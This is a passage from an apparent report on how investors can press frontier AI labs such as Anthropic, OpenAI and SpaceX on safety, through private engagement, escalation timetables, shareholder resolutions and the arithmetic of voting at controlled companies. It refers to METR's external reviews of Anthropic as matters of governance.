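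METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers catch up. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

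| Term | October review | November studies | What an investor could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence the reviewer saw | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report and extensive other non-public data | Access to the underlying test results, with a list of what the reviewer saw |
| Company's power over the text | Veto or redaction; it used neither | Redaction of non-public information; it removed much of the key evidence | No veto, and a stated reason for each type of redaction |
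| What readers learn about redactions | That there were none | That there were some, and whether conclusions depended on them | The right to disclose both, agreed before work starts |

The investor also has to choose which claims the reviewer should check. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, for example that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and describes in an appendix how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. That monitoring is a good candidate for review because Jurkovic and colleagues, who saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, thought it was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An investor who read only the public report would have formed too favourable a view of it.

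A reviewer also needs to be independent. Anthropic accepts in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. An investor can hold Anthropic and other labs to that standard, and ask who pays the evaluators.

Finally, the demand needs a second date, by which the company answers any criticism. Without one, a company can publish a critical review and carry on as before. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its claim that risk from automated research was very low. METR published the review in May in an original and an updated version, because it expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

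None of this proves that investors can obtain such reviews. Anthropic links METR's new access to a commitment it made in September and to a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. An investor that now asked Anthropic for an outside review would be requesting something the company already provides, and might claim unearned credit for it. The useful requests at Anthropic concern access and redactions. Asking for an outside review may still be worthwhile at a lab that publishes less.

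### Turning the demand into a plan

Asset owners can use PRI's *Stewardship for Sustainability Evaluation Tool* to compare fund managers, including on whether they follow through. Under the tool, a good manager gives priority companies milestones with dates and reviews progress at least once a year. If a company misses a milestone, the best managers escalate within a year or explain why they did not. Investors in AI should allow themselves less than a year, because a lab may release several models in that time.

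A workable plan fits on one page:

1. The objective is the single change the investor wants, in words that an outsider could check.
2. Milestones are earlier signs of progress, such as the company agreeing in principle, naming a reviewer and settling the scope.
3. The contact is one named person on each side. The company's contact must be able to reach whoever takes the decision.
4. The deadline is a calendar date. "By the next annual meeting" will not do for a private company that may not hold one.
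5. The trigger is an event that starts the next step, for example no written reply by 30 June.
6. The decision-maker is the person or committee that can order the next step or agree to wait.

Someone other than the person who runs the meetings should decide whether to escalate, because anyone who has spent a year building a relationship with a company has a reason to give it another quarter. The investor can reduce that bias by making escalation the default, so that staff go ahead unless a committee votes to wait and records its reasons. This puts more pressure on the company than a vague policy, and the investor keeps the discretion it would lose under an automatic sale.

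### When a meeting gives way to a letter

Meetings suit the early stage because people can speak informally. The investor learns what the company objects to, and can correct a request that makes no technical sense before anyone has to defend it. The investor should write to the chair once a deadline has passed without an answer, or it is clear that the people it is meeting cannot make the decision.

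The letter creates a record, so a director who has read it can't later claim not to have known about the concern, and the company can't easily dispute what the investor asked for. It also fixes the wording of the demand, which tends to soften over several friendly conversations. A good letter gives the demand, the dates of earlier contact, why the issue affects the investment's value and a date for the reply. It should mention the next step only if the investor has already agreed internally to take it.

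In Britain a company has little reason to treat such a letter as hostile, since the 2020 Code counted contact with the chair as ordinary engagement. At a lab, the larger difficulty is finding the right person to write to. Musk is both chairman and chief executive of SpaceX, so a complaint to the chairman about management goes to the person it is about. An investor there should look for an independent director who heads a relevant committee. A pension fund that holds its stake through a venture fund should usually write instead to the senior partner of the firm that manages the fund.

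### What the PRI's guides advise in private markets

The PRI has written separate guides for investors who buy private companies and for those who lend to them. *Stewardship in Private Equity* (PRI, 2024), a guide for general partners, distinguishes minority investors by their position. A co-investor, which may or may not have a board seat, invests alongside a lead investor that owns the majority. A growth investor buys a minority stake in a company whose founders still own most of it.

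A venture firm's stake in a lab most resembles growth investing, but the PRI assumes in its guide that growth investors will probably have a board seat. No investor has a right to one at OpenAI, because the Foundation appoints every director. The guide's advice for co-investors without a seat is therefore more useful there, even though no lead investor controls the company.

Those co-investors should normally approach the lead investor first. If they go straight to the company, they may confuse its managers about what its owners want, slow decisions down and lose their place in future deals. The PRI also tells general partners to start by persuading their own deal teams, who make the investment and control access to the company. A pension fund should therefore ask to speak to the partner who handles the lab, not to a sustainability officer.

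Majority owners have the most influence while they hold the company, typically for three to seven years, and very little as they sell. Minority co-investors have the most before they invest, when they can still walk away. They can make the deal depend on the company first fixing a problem, or negotiate for a board seat, veto rights or a duty to notify them of serious controversies. In the PRI's 2023 survey, 55% of private equity respondents said they put material environmental, social and governance issues into the 100-day plans for most of their deals. But some investors told the PRI that the clauses on these issues in shareholder agreements are usually so general that their value is doubtful. A promise to "work on" AI safety would be too vague in the same way, like the demand at the start of this section.

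Investors without control sometimes create their own forum. Ardian, a private equity firm, has set up committees at some of the companies in which it holds a minority stake. Every quarter, the committees discuss these issues with the company and its majority shareholder. A lab could agree to such a committee without giving up any control, but the committee could put little pressure on the lab.

The PRI regards escalation as uncommon in private equity and describes it mostly as finding out why a company is delaying. If the company lacks the ability to act, the investor offers training or staff, or breaks the request into smaller steps. If it lacks the will, the investor can show it what competitors do, put the matter on the board's agenda or require regular reports. The most forceful step, used in extreme cases, is for a majority owner to replace the managers, which outside investors can't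 do in a lab that founders or a foundation control. Lack of ability will seldom explain a frontier lab's delay, because the lab can pay for an outside review, though it may struggle to find enough qualified reviewers.

The PRI wrote its guide to private debt with the consultancy Redington, based on interviews and surveys of more than 120 people in private markets. The trade magazine IPE reported that the guide covers engagement with borrowers, other lenders and sponsors, the private equity firms that own many borrowers. David Atkin, the PRI's chief executive, said lenders face significant barriers to stewardship that may not exist elsewhere. The guide calls for lenders and sponsors to work together more closely.

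A lender has no vote, so its influence comes from the loan agreement. That influence is strongest before the lender signs, and it returns when the borrower wants to refinance or needs permission to break a term. At those points, the lender can escalate by setting stricter conditions, charging more or refusing to renew. Labs that borrow to pay for data centres give their lenders these opportunities, which a shareholder in the same lab may never get.

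### Pressing the general partner

The PRI's private equity guide leaves out the limited partner's point of view, but the PRI's evaluation tool covers some of it. The PRI suggests that an asset owner dissatisfied with a manager need not drop the manager, and can instead set a timescale, milestones and consequences, as it would for a company. In the tool, the PRI advises owners in pooled funds to check a manager's approach before appointing the manager. At that stage, a limited partner can ask for a side letter, a separate agreement with the general partner, requiring the firm to report each year on the issues it has raised with each lab.

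Once the money is in the fund, the limited partner can ask the general partner in writing to take up its demand. If that fails, it can go to the advisory committee, a group of usually larger limited partners that the general partner consults on conflicts of interest, valuations and exceptions to the fund's rules. The committee can't normally order the general partner to press a company, but raising the complaint there lets other limited partners hear it. Limited partners sometimes hesitate because they can lose their limited liability if they take control of the fund's business. Delaware law, which governs many American funds, expressly allows them to advise the general partner and sit on such a committee.

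An investor's strongest threat to a venture firm is to decline its next fund. Suppose a pension fund committed $40 million to a $1 billion venture fund that charges 2% a year. It pays $800,000 a year in fees, or $8 million over ten years if the charge stays constant. A general partner that could not replace this client in its next fund would lose about $8 million in fees, plus its share of any profits on the money. If the general partner sees a 90% chance of replacing the client, its expected loss in fees is only $800,000. It will weigh that against the risk that an irritated lab offers it fewer shares in a later round.

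A venture firm with a large gain on a successful lab may have more willing limited partners than it can accept, so losing one may hardly affect it. Several limited partners that ask the same question, each before deciding whether to invest in the next fund, are harder to replace.

### How often private engagement succeeds

The best-known figures come from listed companies. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) uses the records of one large institutional investor that pressed American companies on environmental, social and governance issues between 1999 and 2009. The investor had 2,152 engagements with 613 companies, and 18% of them succeeded. In the year after a successful engagement began, the company's shares returned about 7% more than those of comparable companies. Shares showed no unusual return after unsuccessful engagements.

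The 18% success rate depends on what the investor asked for and on its own judgement of when a company had complied. The share returns are even weaker evidence, because the investor may have been good at picking companies that were about to improve anyway. Success was also more likely at companies that cared about their reputation and had the capacity to change. Frontier labs probably meet both conditions, which is the best reason to think private talks with them might work.

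A success rate that low can look much better in a stewardship report. If an investor presses ten companies a year and each has an 18% chance of agreeing, independently of the others, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86%. The investor will have a success to describe in most years, even though about eight in ten of its attempts fail. Clients should therefore ask for the number of attempts as well as the best example.

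*Behind the Scenes* (McCahery, Sautner and Starks, 2016) found that private pressure is common among institutional investors. Of the 143 surveyed, most of them large, 63% had held direct discussions with management in the previous five years, and 45% had spoken privately to directors without managers present. Respondents generally tried to intervene before they considered selling. The survey recorded what investors said they did and not how companies responded, so it gives no success rate. Investors who care about governance were probably also more willing to answer.

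Both studies describe companies whose boards had reason to fear a vote or a sale of shares. Outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders at Anthropic or SpaceX, and a private lab that is offered more money than it needs can ignore an investor who leaves. The subject of the demand also matters, because a company can easily publish a policy, but a lab that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Dimson and colleagues' 18% is therefore probably too optimistic for demands that would slow a lab down, though perhaps not for demands that would only require more disclosure.

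### What investors have asked of AI companies

The largest documented effort concerns technology companies in general. The World Benchmarking Alliance (2025), which assesses companies' social and environmental performance, reports on a coalition of 64 investors with $11.3 trillion that engages companies on ethical AI. Between 2022 and 2024, 19 of the 44 companies it targeted published new AI principles. That is 43%, more than double the rate in *Active Ownership*. But principles are easy to publish, and the period includes the release of ChatGPT, when many companies had their own reasons to write some. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have published them anyway. The coalition now asks how companies put their principles into practice.

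Other investors have published similar expectations. Stewardship leaders at institutions with $55 trillion want boards to explain who oversees AI and how directors learn about it, according to EY's *Five ways boards can respond to investor expectations on AI*. Sodali's *Investor Expectations and Company Disclosures on Governance of AI* (2026) reviewed guidelines and practices at 65 investment managers and concluded that investors expect more than companies disclose. The voting adviser Glass Lewis found that only 28% of the S&P 100 disclosed both board oversight of AI and an AI policy in 2025 (*US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

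These requests suit a bank or retailer that uses AI. A frontier lab could satisfy most of them by naming a board committee and publishing a policy, without changing how it tests or releases a model. This may be partly because of who writes the requests. The investors at the roundtables for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) came mostly from stewardship teams that work on listed shares.

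Another reason is that investors have not decided what they want. Caldecott (2026) observes in *What do investors believe about AI?* that few have worked out their beliefs about AI and fewer have written them down. In October 2026 investors with more than $11 trillion published joint expectations covering policies, board oversight, evidence of implementation and assessments of impact. They took no position on questions that divide investors, such as whether developers should release their most capable models openly.

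Caldecott and colleagues list fifteen such questions, including whether progress should slow and whether labs should submit to independent audit. Each has two answers, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possible sets of beliefs, although in practice the answers cluster. Two investors could both ask a lab for "responsible AI" but want opposite decisions about its next model, if one most fears a catastrophe and the other most fears that a rival power will get ahead. Each investor should settle its answers before writing a demand or joining someone else's.

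There is little evidence of private pressure by the labs' own backers. Microsoft and several venture investors pressed for Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, but the staff also threatened to leave, so it is hard to judge how much the investors contributed. The investors also wanted a chief executive reinstated, so the case doesn't show how a lab would respond to a request for more caution.

Anthropic's investors had an obvious reason to contact the company in 2026, when it was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models. No investor has publicly confirmed what it asked for or whether the company changed its position as a result. In such a dispute, private pressure can also push a company towards fewer safeguards, if investors fear losing government contracts more than they fear misuse.

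### How private talks fail

The most common failure is a conversation that never ends. The company offers another meeting, sends a better-informed executive or promises an update after the next release, and each offer looks like progress. A milestone with a date helps the investor tell whether the progress is real. A distinction in the PRI's private equity guide also helps. Collecting data merely to fill in a report is not stewardship, but it becomes stewardship when the investor expects the figures to improve or presses the company to publish them. By that standard, a pension fund that sends a lab an annual questionnaire and just files the answers is not practising stewardship.

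Confidentiality can hide inaction by both labs and investors. A lab has good reasons to keep security details private, but an investor can use the same secrecy to avoid admitting that it asked for nothing or gave up. Drawing on METR's terms with Anthropic, an investor could agree to keep the talks private but retain the right to disclose that it made a request, whether the deadline has passed and whether the company met it. The investor's clients could then judge its work without learning anything that would help the lab's competitors.

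Private meetings can also give an investor information that stops it from trading. American rules generally bar a listed company from giving selected shareholders important unpublished facts unless they agree to keep them confidential. A shareholder that agrees usually can't buy or sell until the facts become public. These rules now apply to meetings with Anthropic and SpaceX. A fund that has to trade every day to match an index may prefer not to receive sensitive information. It can tell the company so in writing before each meeting, or send a separate team that doesn't share what it hears with the fund's traders. Before accepting inside information, the fund should agree with the company on a date by which the company will have published it or it will be out of date.

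Private stakes carry a similar risk, because an investor that sells shares in a private lab while knowing of an undisclosed safety failure may face a fraud claim from the buyer. An investor that learns more about a lab may therefore find it harder to sell its stake.

### An 18-month ladder for a stake in OpenAI

Suppose the pension fund's $40 million is in a $1 billion venture fund that owns OpenAI shares. The pension fund has a seat on the venture fund's advisory committee, and the general partner plans to raise its next fund in 2028. The pension fund wants OpenAI to publish, by 31 March 2028, an outside review of its risk assessment for its most capable model, including any model it uses only internally. The reviewer must hold no OpenAI equity and must disclose what evidence it saw and whether OpenAI removed any. Staff first check what OpenAI already publishes, so that they don't ask for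 something it has done.

| Date | What should have happened | Next step if it has not | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 2027 | The investment committee approves the demand and this timetable; staff know how the fund holds the shares and what it may disclose | Do not start until both are done | Investment committee |
| 26 February 2027 | The partner who handles OpenAI has met staff and agreed to pass on the request | Letter to the firm's senior partner, with 30 days to reply | Head of stewardship |
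| 30 April 2027 | The firm confirms in writing when it sent the request and to whom | Raise it at the advisory committee | Head of stewardship |
| 30 July 2027 | OpenAI has agreed, refused or made a counter-offer | Ask other limited partners to press the firm for an answer | Chief investment officer |
| 30 November 2027 | OpenAI has named the reviewer and the scope | Warn the firm in writing that a commitment to the next fund is in doubt | Chief investment officer |
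| 31 March 2028 | OpenAI has published the review | Staff report separately on what OpenAI did and what the firm did | Investment committee |
| 14 July 2028 | The trustees have decided on the next fund and told the firm why | No further step: the trustees must decide by this date | Board of trustees |

An explicit refusal at any point triggers the next step immediately, since waiting for the deadline would gain nothing. The March report covers the firm and OpenAI separately because the firm controls only its own effort. If the firm passed on the request, followed it up and reported a refusal honestly, it did what its client asked, and the trustees may reasonably invest with it again. If the firm never sent the request, they have a reason to leave even if OpenAI published a review on its own initiative.

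A listing by OpenAI would interrupt the plan. Lawyers usually restrict what a company says while it prepares an offering, so OpenAI's silence in July 2027 might reflect legal advice. The general partner should ask whether OpenAI will answer after the listing, and by when. Existing holders typically can't sell for several months after a listing. After that, the venture fund may sell its shares or hand them to its limited partners, and handing them over would make the pension fund a direct shareholder. Staff should redraw the timetable within 30 days of the prospectus to make use of any votes those shares carry.

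Most requests like this one fail even at listed companies, so the trustees should discuss the last row before they approve the first. If they would invest in the next fund regardless, staff should delete the November warning, because the general partner knows how much its clients want access to OpenAI and probably won't believe the warning.

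## Voting against directors and filing resolutions

Once private requests have failed, a shareholder in a listed American company can object formally at the annual meeting by voting against directors or putting its own resolution to a vote. Few shareholders attend. Most read the proxy statement, the company's description of each item, and use a proxy card to tell someone else how to vote their shares. Getting a resolution into the proxy statement helps an investor greatly, because the company then pays to put it to every shareholder.

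### What a vote against a director does

Under plurality voting, Delaware's default rule, the nominees with the most votes win. Boards usually nominate one person per seat, so each nominee could win with a single vote, and shareholders who object can only withhold their support. Most large American companies have switched to majority voting, under which an unopposed nominee needs more votes for than against, so one with 45% in favour and 55% against would lose.

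A director who loses an election may stay on the board, because under Delaware law directors remain in office until a successor takes over or they resign. Companies with majority voting therefore usually require a losing director to offer to resign, but the other directors can refuse the offer and often do.

A large protest vote works mainly as a warning. The voting adviser Glass Lewis has long expected boards to respond when at least 20% of votes go against management, and a board that does nothing risks a worse result the next year. The count doesn't show why investors voted against management, so an investor should write to the board with its reasons. It should also vote against the director responsible for the problem, such as the head of the committee that oversees AI risk.

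There is some evidence that boards respond to campaigns against directors. Del Guercio, Seery and Woidtke (2008), in *Do Boards Pay Attention When Institutional Investor Activists "Just Vote No"?*, studied such campaigns at American companies between 1990 and 2003. The companies' operating performance improved afterwards, and their boards dismissed chief executives unusually often. But the investors were mostly complaining about poor results, which gave directors a reason of their own to act. Investors who want a lab with fast-growing sales to slow down would find it much harder to persuade its board.

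*Shareholder Engagement in Flux* (Nowell, Barros and Reed, 2026) reports that campaigns of this kind are becoming more common. Norway's sovereign wealth fund took the same approach at Microsoft in December 2025. It opposed re-electing Satya Nadella as chair because he was also chief executive, but he kept both posts.

### Who may file a resolution, and why the result rarely binds

Rule 14a-8 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, requires a listed company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement. The SEC adopted the rule in 1942. To qualify, a shareholder must have held voting shares worth at least:

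- $2,000 for three years;
- $15,000 for two years; or
- $25,000 for one year.

Shareholders can't combine their holdings to reach an ownership threshold for filing a proposal. Each may submit one proposal per meeting, of up to 500 words including the supporting argument, and must keep the shares until the meeting. The usual deadline is 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. The filer must also offer times to discuss the proposal with the company. Many filers withdraw their proposals in exchange for a concession.

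Delaware law gives the board, not the shareholders, the power to manage the company. A resolution ordering the board to delay a model would intrude on that power, so the company could leave it out of the proxy statement as improper under state law. Filers therefore word resolutions as requests for a report or a policy, which the board can legally ignore even if 90% of shareholders support them. Shareholders can adopt binding bylaws, but these mostly concern procedure.

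*SEC Move Would Make it Harder for Shareholders to Push Companies* (Attanayake, 2026) points out that companies can still feel pressure to take a proposal seriously. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) examined advisory proposals that had won a majority. Boards were more likely to carry out those with higher support and more influential sponsors, and directors who carried out proposals were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats. Because the study covered only winning proposals, most of them about corporate governance, it offers little evidence about how a board would respond to an AI proposal that gets 15% of the vote.

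### How companies keep resolutions off the ballot

Rule 14a-8 lists 13 grounds on which a company can exclude a proposal that meets the filing requirements. The company can say, for example, that it has already done what the filer wants, or that the proposal concerns the election of a particular director. The ground that matters most for AI is "ordinary business", which covers managers' day-to-day decisions. Filers answer that their subject is a significant policy issue that goes beyond daily management. *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Sykes, 2026) traces social policy proposals to the 1960s and 1970s, and companies and filers have argued over this boundary ever since.

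Until recently, the SEC's staff informally reviewed whether companies could exclude shareholder proposals. A company would ask for a "no-action" letter, in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if it did so. In January 2024 the staff refused to let Apple and Disney exclude proposals on AI from the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. Apple had argued that its use of AI was ordinary business. Its shareholders voted on the proposal the next month, and more than a third supported it.

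The staff withdrew from this role in two stages. In November 2025 they stopped ruling on almost every ground for exclusion. IR Impact's *Proxy season 2026* (2026) quotes their explanation that a long government shutdown had left them short of time and resources. A company could still get a letter of no objection by stating that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The staff had issued 84 formal responses by 30 January, according to Patomak's *A New Chapter for Shareholder Proposals* (2026). On 14 August 2026 they stopped issuing no-objection letters too, as Keel, May and Pustulka report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

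The August announcement also ended staff rulings on the one ground still open, that a proposal is improper under state law. SEC chairman Paul Atkins had suggested in October 2025 that this ground might cover advisory proposals in general, if Delaware law gives shareholders no right to make them. *Rule 14a-8 in the Spotlight* (2026) found that no company tried the argument in the 2026 season. A company that tries it now will not need the staff's agreement, but it could face a lawsuit or a protest vote against its directors.

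On 16 September the SEC went further and proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8, leaving shareholder proposals to state law and companies' own documents. The agency argues that the rule exceeds the SEC's legal authority and has inhibited the development of state law (SEC, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)*, 2026). Critics of the rule also complain that filers promote special interests with little connection to shareholder value (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Considerations for Shareholder Proposals in a Post-Rule 14a-8 World*). Investors who want to keep the rule call it a "cornerstone" of American corporate governance (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*).

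Rule 14a-8 remains in force for now. The SEC allowed 60 days for comments after official publication and must adopt a final rule before anything changes. The law firm Haynes Boone (2026) expects opponents to challenge any repeal in court.

Without the rule, a shareholder could still raise a proposal at the meeting if the company's bylaws allowed it, but would normally have to pay to send its own materials to other shareholders. The SEC also wants to give companies more freedom in how they vote the proxies they hold on such proposals. Shareholders who returned the company's proxy card without knowing about such a proposal could end up voting against it, unless they had used a new option to withhold that authority.

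Investors can protect themselves by asking companies to keep the current rights voluntarily. The National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group, filed proposals asking for this at Procter & Gamble, Microsoft and Oracle. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) reports that Microsoft settled and agreed to preserve the rights through 2027, while Oracle included the proposal in its proxy statement. An investor planning a campaign at Microsoft therefore has more certainty than one at a company that has made no such promise.

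### The Texas threshold at SpaceX

Texas lets some listed companies set much stricter requirements for shareholder proposals, and SpaceX has adopted them. According to the law firm Haynes Boone's guide to the statute, a shareholder or group must own voting shares worth at least $1 million or 3% of the company, whichever is less. Three per cent of SpaceX would cost tens of billions of dollars, so the $1 million threshold applies. The holder must also have owned the shares for six months and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Director nominations and procedural motions are exempt.

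Most pension funds could meet the $1 million threshold. It mainly excludes individuals and small campaigning funds, which file many American proposals. The duty to solicit would normally be the larger expense, since the filer has to contact the holders of two thirds of the votes. But Musk has more than 80% of the votes at SpaceX, so on a literal reading a filer could satisfy this condition by sending its materials to him alone, although he would presumably vote against the proposal.

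A shareholder who has held $25,000 of SpaceX stock for a year would qualify to file a proposal under the federal rule but not under the Texas test. SpaceX could exclude the proposal as improper under state law, and the shareholder could no longer ask the SEC's staff to decide whether the exclusion was right. Because SpaceX also sends many disputes to arbitration, a fund that plans to file should meet the Texas conditions from the start. Bruce Herbert, who runs an investment firm in Seattle, told Sen, Kerber and McGee of Reuters that the combined terms shut shareholders out of voting, the courts and the proposal process at the same time.

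### Why neither step works at a private lab

Federal proxy rules generally apply only to companies that have registered their shares with the SEC. A private lab does not send out a proxy statement, so an investor has no document in which to place a resolution. The lab also does not need to hold a public meeting.

Most decisions that require shareholders' approval happen by written consent. Unless the charter forbids it, Delaware law lets shareholders act without a meeting if holders with enough votes sign a document. Suppose a lab needs a majority to change its charter, and three funds and the founders together hold 58% of the votes. They can make the change by signing. The other shareholders may not learn about it until the company sends the legally required notice afterwards, when it is too late to speak against the change or gather support.

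OpenAI's investors have no vote on directors, and investors in other private labs can usually elect a director only as a group, if at all. An investor has some influence when a company needs its signature. A funding round may require existing holders to approve new shares or give up their right to buy some of them. If the company needs consent from holders of 60% of the preferred stock and has consent from holders of 55%, a holder with 6% can ask for something in return. If the company already has 65%, it can close the round without that holder. An investor should find out how much support the company already has before refusing to sign. When it first invests, it can also negotiate for several days' notice before any written consent takes effect.

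### What a lost vote can reveal

A founder-controlled listed company holds votes that its outside shareholders can't win. They can still use the results to estimate the independent vote, which excludes the controller and other insiders.

Let *c* be the controller's share of the votes cast, *r* the proposal's total support and *s* its support among independent shareholders. If the controller opposes the proposal, all the support comes from the independent part of the vote, which is 1 − *c*. Therefore:

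r = s × (1 − c), so s = r / (1 − c).

If a controller casts 61% of the votes against a proposal and total support is 20%, the company can report that 80% of votes opposed it, even though about 51% of the independent votes (0.20 / 0.39) supported it.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The controller casts every vote against the proposal. At Alphabet, this means that both founders must oppose it.
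- The controller's share refers to votes cast. Published figures usually give its share of all votes that exist, which is lower because some other shareholders don't vote.
- Nobody else belongs with the controller. Directors, employees and friendly charities may vote with management too.

Turnout can considerably change the estimate of independent support. If the controller has 61% of all votes and the other holders cast only 80% of theirs, the controller has 61 / (61 + 31.2), or about 66%, of the votes cast. The same 20% total then implies independent support of about 59%, instead of 51% at full turnout. An investor should use the vote counts in the company's official results, which American companies must file within four business days of the meeting.

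At Anthropic, the founders' special share and their ordinary stock together give them roughly 57.5% of the general vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei also votes the shares of two charities. Those votes may raise the founders' total. The voting formula would not work if the founders deadlocked.

Companies can also use low vote totals to stop a proposal from returning. Rule 14a-8 lets them exclude a proposal on substantially the same subject as one from the previous five years if the latest vote was within the past three years and support was below 5% after one vote, 15% after two, or 25% after three or more. The controller's votes count in these percentages, so the hurdle is far higher at a controlled company. The table assumes that every shareholder votes.

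| Company | Controllers' share of votes | Highest total a proposal can reach | Total at which half of independent votes are in favour | Independent support needed for a 25% total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about 51% | 49% | 24.5% | 51% |
| Anthropic | about 57.5% | 42.5% | 21.3% | 59% |
| Meta | about 61% | 39% | 19.5% | 64% |
| SpaceX | 85.1% before listing | 14.9% | 7.5% | Impossible |

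At SpaceX, a proposal could fail the 15% test after its second vote even if every independent shareholder supported it. Particle News reports a slightly lower voting share for Musk before the listing, 83.8%. At that level, the proposal would need about 93% of the independent vote to pass the test. SpaceX investors should vary the subject of their proposals, or expect only two votes on the same subject in a short period.

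### Whether controlled boards respond

In the longest-running test of these resolutions, shareholders at Meta and Alphabet have asked for equal votes per share almost every year for more than a decade. Support has typically been between a quarter and a third of all votes, which implies a clear majority of independent votes at both companies. Neither company has given up unequal voting. This is unsurprising, since the founders would lose control by agreeing, but it shows that a founder can disregard the independent majority for years without an obvious penalty.

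A less demanding request can achieve more. In 2020 Alphabet's shareholders voted down a proposal for a board committee on human rights risks. Later that year the company added civil and human rights to the risks its audit committee reviews, but it did not create a new committee. Employees and politicians were also pressing the company, so the vote may have contributed little.

The independent vote also matters to voting advisers. Glass Lewis has long considered how unaffiliated shareholders vote at companies with unequal voting rights, and it expects the company to respond when most of them back a proposal. If the company does not respond, Glass Lewis may recommend voting against directors. The founder can still re-elect those directors, so an investor should decide before filing how it will use the independent result. Support of 51% among independent shareholders could justify a public letter,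 while 12% would suggest that the investor has not yet persuaded its peers.

### AI resolutions since 2024

Of the AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft in 2024, the one with the most support was at Microsoft, which has no controlling shareholder. The figures below for independent shareholders assume full turnout and that the founders of Alphabet, Meta and Amazon opposed the proposals. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had about a tenth of its votes.

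| Company and meeting | Filer and demand | Total support | Estimated independent support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, May 2024 | AFL-CIO: a new board committee on AI | about 10% | about 11% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Arjuna Capital: yearly report on misinformation from generative AI | about 17% | about 44% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Arjuna Capital: a similar report | about 18% | about 37% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | NLPC: report on the risks of improperly using outside data to train AI | about 36% | about 36% |

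Microsoft's total was twice Alphabet's, but independent shareholders at the two companies supported the proposals at similar rates. If turnout among Meta's other holders was 80%, the estimate there would rise to about half. The demands differ, so the table can't show which company's shareholders worry most about AI. Investors may also find it easier to support a report than a new committee, which would help explain Amazon's low figure.

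All four boards had opposed the proposals, and the companies' later conduct gives little sign that the votes changed much. A year later, Amazon had still not created the committee. In January 2025 Meta ended its US fact-checking programme with outside organisations, contrary to what supporters of a misinformation report would have wanted. The following month, Alphabet dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. The resolution was not about weapons, but the company had clearly not become more cautious in general.

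Microsoft already published an annual report on responsible AI and continued publishing it. It had promised the first one in July 2023, before shareholders voted on an earlier AI misinformation proposal that December. A filer who claimed the report as a success would be taking credit for an existing plan.

In 2026, investors asked more about energy and government customers. In May, García Villarejo (2026) reported in *La IA abre un nuevo frente climático para las grandes tecnológicas* that shareholders wanted Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they would reconcile their climate promises with the power demand of data centres. In June, investors together managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services. Norway's sovereign wealth fund supported them, according to Nolan (2026) in *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs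 push for Google oversight*. Such an explanation could reveal harmful uses of a model, but not whether the model is safe to build.

The newest proposals listed on SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* page are filings for 2027 at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, each seeking a report on the return on AI spending. None covers catastrophic risk, although the group notes on the same page that the labs acknowledge dangers that may be existential.

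SOC Investment Group (2026) asks Amazon what return it earns on its data centres, its own models and its stakes in AI labs, and how much future revenue it would need to match its returns of the past ten years. The group says that Amazon's capital spending has risen from $4.6 billion in 2015 to around $220 billion in 2026, and that its free cash flow over the latest twelve months was minus $42 billion. Amazon's shares fell 7% after it reported higher spending than analysts had expected in the third quarter.

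Investors who disagree about existential risk could all want those figures, so the proposal may win more support than a safety demand would. The figures could also help an investor concerned about safety, because a company under pressure to earn back its spending has a stronger reason to release models quickly. But Amazon could answer the proposal in full without mentioning how a lab tests its models, and shareholders might respond to the figures by demanding faster sales. An investor that supports the proposal for safety reasons should say so in writing and make a separate request about testing.

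### Reaching a lab through its listed backers

If shareholders won a vote at Microsoft or Amazon, the company would still have to bargain with the lab. Amazon's holding was worth roughly $206 billion at Anthropic's offer price, if Anthropic has about 17 billion shares. But Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%, according to Rijo, so it can't gain more influence just by buying more shares. It owned 14.6% of the stock after the offering, so the cap presumably uses another measure or leaves out some shares.

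The backers' contracts give them other ways to apply pressure, but for commercial ends. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Such targets encourage growth and could work against a shareholder who wants Anthropic to release models more slowly. Amazon and Microsoft also sell computing power to the labs, so a pause in development could reduce their revenue.

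The chance of success shrinks with each step. If an investor has a 10% chance of winning a majority at Amazon, the board then has a 40% chance of acting, and Anthropic then has a 25% chance of conceding, the overall chance is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1%. With a 40% chance of a majority and the other two unchanged, it would still be only 4%. These figures are illustrative guesses, and a proposal can influence a board without winning a majority.

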